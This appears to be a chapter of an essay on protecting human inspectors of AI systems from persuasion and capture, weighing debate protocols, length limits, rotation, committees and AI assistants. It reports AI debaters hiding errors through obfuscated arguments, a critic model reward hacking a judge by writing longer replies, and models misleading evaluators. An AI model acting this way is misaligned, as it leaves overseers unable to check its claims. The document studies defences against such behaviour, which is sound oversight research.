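A debate can let a person settle a dispute about something she could never check as a whole. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation, and the reviewer objects to a single step. In the end they disagree only about which version of a software library the live machine uses, and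 a person can look that up without reading the program.

In a debate, the dishonest side can defeat this safeguard by splitting its claim into many parts that are each very hard to check. The honest side may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, so the judge thinks it has no answer. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, arose unprompted in debates that Beth Barnes studied in 2020.

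Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what each side has to prove. The prover still breaks the claim into parts, but the other side, the estimator, only gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part alone. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give the parts low probabilities and win, because the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this, on average, with about as much computing effort as the prover.

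The drawback is that the method rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. An argument is unstable if tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps can change the verdict. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any of them is false. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Nobody could settle such a small difference over a single step, yet the verdict depends on it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments.

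This theorem is about idealised players, and it needs a judge who answers the final small question correctly. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by the way that version defined stability. The error illustrates how hard long arguments are to check, even for people who want them to be right.

### Shorter and slower

In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when it had to match human length and speed. Limits on length and speed would also guard against information capture.

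Researchers who train AI systems to debate now rely on length limits. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early trials without a limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer than when it read only the solution. Solutions peaked at 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% without a critic.

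That judge was an AI, and people may not share its bias toward long answers. But the persuasion experiments give some reason to think they do, since the number of claims predicted how much people changed their views.

A limit also cuts off good explanations. The same researchers say their limit kept the critic from making its case with enough detail and clarity, even where more detail might have helped the judge. An inspector could reduce this problem by asking for a one-page answer of numbered claims, allowing any attachments, and opening an attachment only to check the claim it supports. She could then skip attachments that support none of the claims.

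A limit also cannot stop a system from writing a thousand short answers and sending the most persuasive one. In the 2025 experiments, choosing among drafts made answers only slightly more persuasive, so this gap seems minor for now.

Delay is easier to impose, because the inspector can reply the next morning. It does the most harm when the decision is urgent, and an inspected party can try to make a decision seem urgent. The hospital system's argument about delayed scans pressures the inspector to decide that day.

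### Rotation, and deciding separately

Supervisors need to be close to the industry to understand fast-changing markets, but that closeness also exposes them to capture, which Pagliari calls a paradox. Several contributors to his book suggest moving supervisors between firms every so often, as many countries do with auditors. Recalls rose at factories that the same investigator kept visiting, which supports rotation, though the rise has several possible explanations.

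Rotation wastes knowledge that inspectors have built up. David Green, a former British regulator, argues in the same book that supervisors need a certain length and breadth of service to understand the market as a whole. This supports keeping people in the profession, as Mervyn King wanted as governor of the Bank of England, but they can still be moved between banks. A new inspector of an AI system would also start without knowing its past mistakes, and such knowledge helped Jones and colleagues' students resist a bad adviser.

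When the inspected party is an AI system, the hospitals can rotate it as well as the inspector. A banker remembers which arguments worked on last year's examiner, but the hospitals could begin each inspection with a copy of the system that has no record of earlier inspections. That copy would know about Sunday night only from the logs. Its account would be easier to check, but the inspector would lose anything the system had remembered that the logs don't contain.

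Another option is to have one person question the system and another decide. The first lists the system's claims and marks which ones she has checked. The second has never talked to the system and sees only the list, so he can't grow fond of the system or feel rude for doubting it. A bare list is safer than a summary, because a persuasive summary could pass her sympathies on to him.

A committee could make the decision instead. David Strachan, another former British regulator, recommends this for a bank's most important verdicts. Nobody seems to have tested it on inspectors, but Carro and colleagues had small groups of people discuss a debate they had read. The discussion made no difference: 63.0% of individual answers were right before it and 62.2% after. Voting added only a little accuracy. Single judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for majority votes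 counted from people's separate answers and 65.3% when confident people's votes counted for more. Voting might help more where one member is captured and the others aren't.

Forcing a committee to agree looks like a mistake. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of one AI model to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. That test didn't involve people, but Beim described a similar pressure towards consensus at the New York Fed.

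### Inspectors who say they don't understand

Hakenes and Schnabel also suggest shielding regulators from career pressure. This follows from their model, in which a weak regulator decides as well as a strong one if she can admit her limits without hurting her career. They don't say how to shield her.

One safeguard would be to give inspectors a third verdict besides "compliant" and "breach": "I couldn't follow this". The system would then have to give a simpler explanation, or the case would go to a specialist. The hospitals could also occasionally slip in an explanation they know is nonsense. "I couldn't follow this" would then sometimes be the correct verdict, and an inspector who never admitted confusion would look worse than one who did.

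Senior staff matter as much as forms in protecting an inspector's judgement. After the crisis, the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office recommended that the Fund encourage staff to challenge management's views and let them issue some reports without the board's endorsement.

Some evidence suggests that people can tell when they are likely to be wrong. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 61% of all answers after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An employer who acted only on those answers would make fewer mistakes. But only 28% of answers met that threshold, so somebody would still need to decide nearly three quarters of the cases.

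An inspector's confidence seems to be a worse guide when the inspector has heard only one side. Rahman and colleagues scored judges' confidence with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always saying "50%" gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, where they heard only one side. The debate score is slightly better than they would have got by always saying "50%", and the consultancy score is worse.

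A lazy inspector might use the third verdict to avoid difficult work, which would penalize an honest system with a complicated story. The verdict also doesn't help an inspector who wrongly believes she has understood. Most of the evaluators that Wen's models misled probably thought they had understood.

### AI assistants for inspectors

Hakenes and Schnabel quote the economist Gylfi Zoega on two lawyers from a regulator visiting a bank. They see 19 cars outside, then find 19 lawyers inside ready to destroy any argument they make. If the two do really well, he adds, the bank offers them a job. Hakenes and Schnabel's remaining suggestion is to close the gap in skill and pay between regulators and banks, which is expensive.

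An AI assistant might close some of the skill gap for much less. It could read every command the hospital system gives and point out the odd ones. It could also act as the opposing advocate and look for flaws in the system's explanation.

It is less clear whether an assistant could also be trusted to judge the explanation. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges told to imitate people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But Carro and colleagues got mixed results from AI judges weaker than the debaters. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

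The greater danger is that the assistant has the same faults as the system. In the last section's example, a very good arguer left the inspector 80.5% sure that the system was compliant, when she needed to be 90% sure to clear it. Suppose an assistant also checks the explanation, and accepts 90% of true ones and 30% of false ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, an explanation that convinces them both makes her about 92.5% sure, and she can clear the system. But suppose that in half of all violations the assistant shares the system's blind spot and accepts any explanation. It then accepts 65% of false explanations, and she should be only 85% sure. If she doesn't know about the blind spot, she will clear systems that she shouldn't.

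Carro and colleagues found some evidence that mixed panels protect judgement better than uniform ones. They tested panels of seven AI judges and gave some of the judges a false belief at the start. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time during discussion, but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the judges were models from several companies and each had a different persona, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Adding more judges without mixing them brought no clear benefit.

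An inspector should therefore choose an assistant made by a different developer from the system she is inspecting, and preferably use more than one assistant. This is no guarantee, because companies train their models on much of the same text. She can measure part of the problem by planting faults in the logs and counting how many the assistant misses, but she can only plant the kinds of faults that somebody has thought of. She also has to keep doubting the assistant, which the experienced radiologists failed to do with the product they had learned to trust.

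### Which safeguard stops what

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | Persuasion during the inspection, including appeals to fairness | Persuasion while officials write the rules, and cases nobody foresaw |
| Independent measurement | False accounts of the facts, and trust based on status | Disputes about what a rule means |
| Opposed advocates | Omissions and one-sided interpretations | Errors that both sides share, and true arguments too delicate to defend |
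| Limits on length and speed | Overload, and pressure to decide at once | A short argument chosen from many drafts |
| Rotation and separate deciders | Friendship and shared identity | Beliefs common to the whole profession |
| Protection for admitting confusion | Capture by sophistication | Arguments the inspector wrongly thinks she understands |
| AI assistants | Overload and lack of skill | Errors that the assistant shares with the system |

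Only the first row offers much protection to an inspector whose values have shifted. If a year of reasonable talk about delayed scans has made her less troubled by clearing violators, a measurement won't show it, and she won't report being confused because she isn't. The hospitals can limit the damage by writing down the 90% threshold before she starts using the system, and by requiring her, before lowering it, to consult someone who has never talked to the system.
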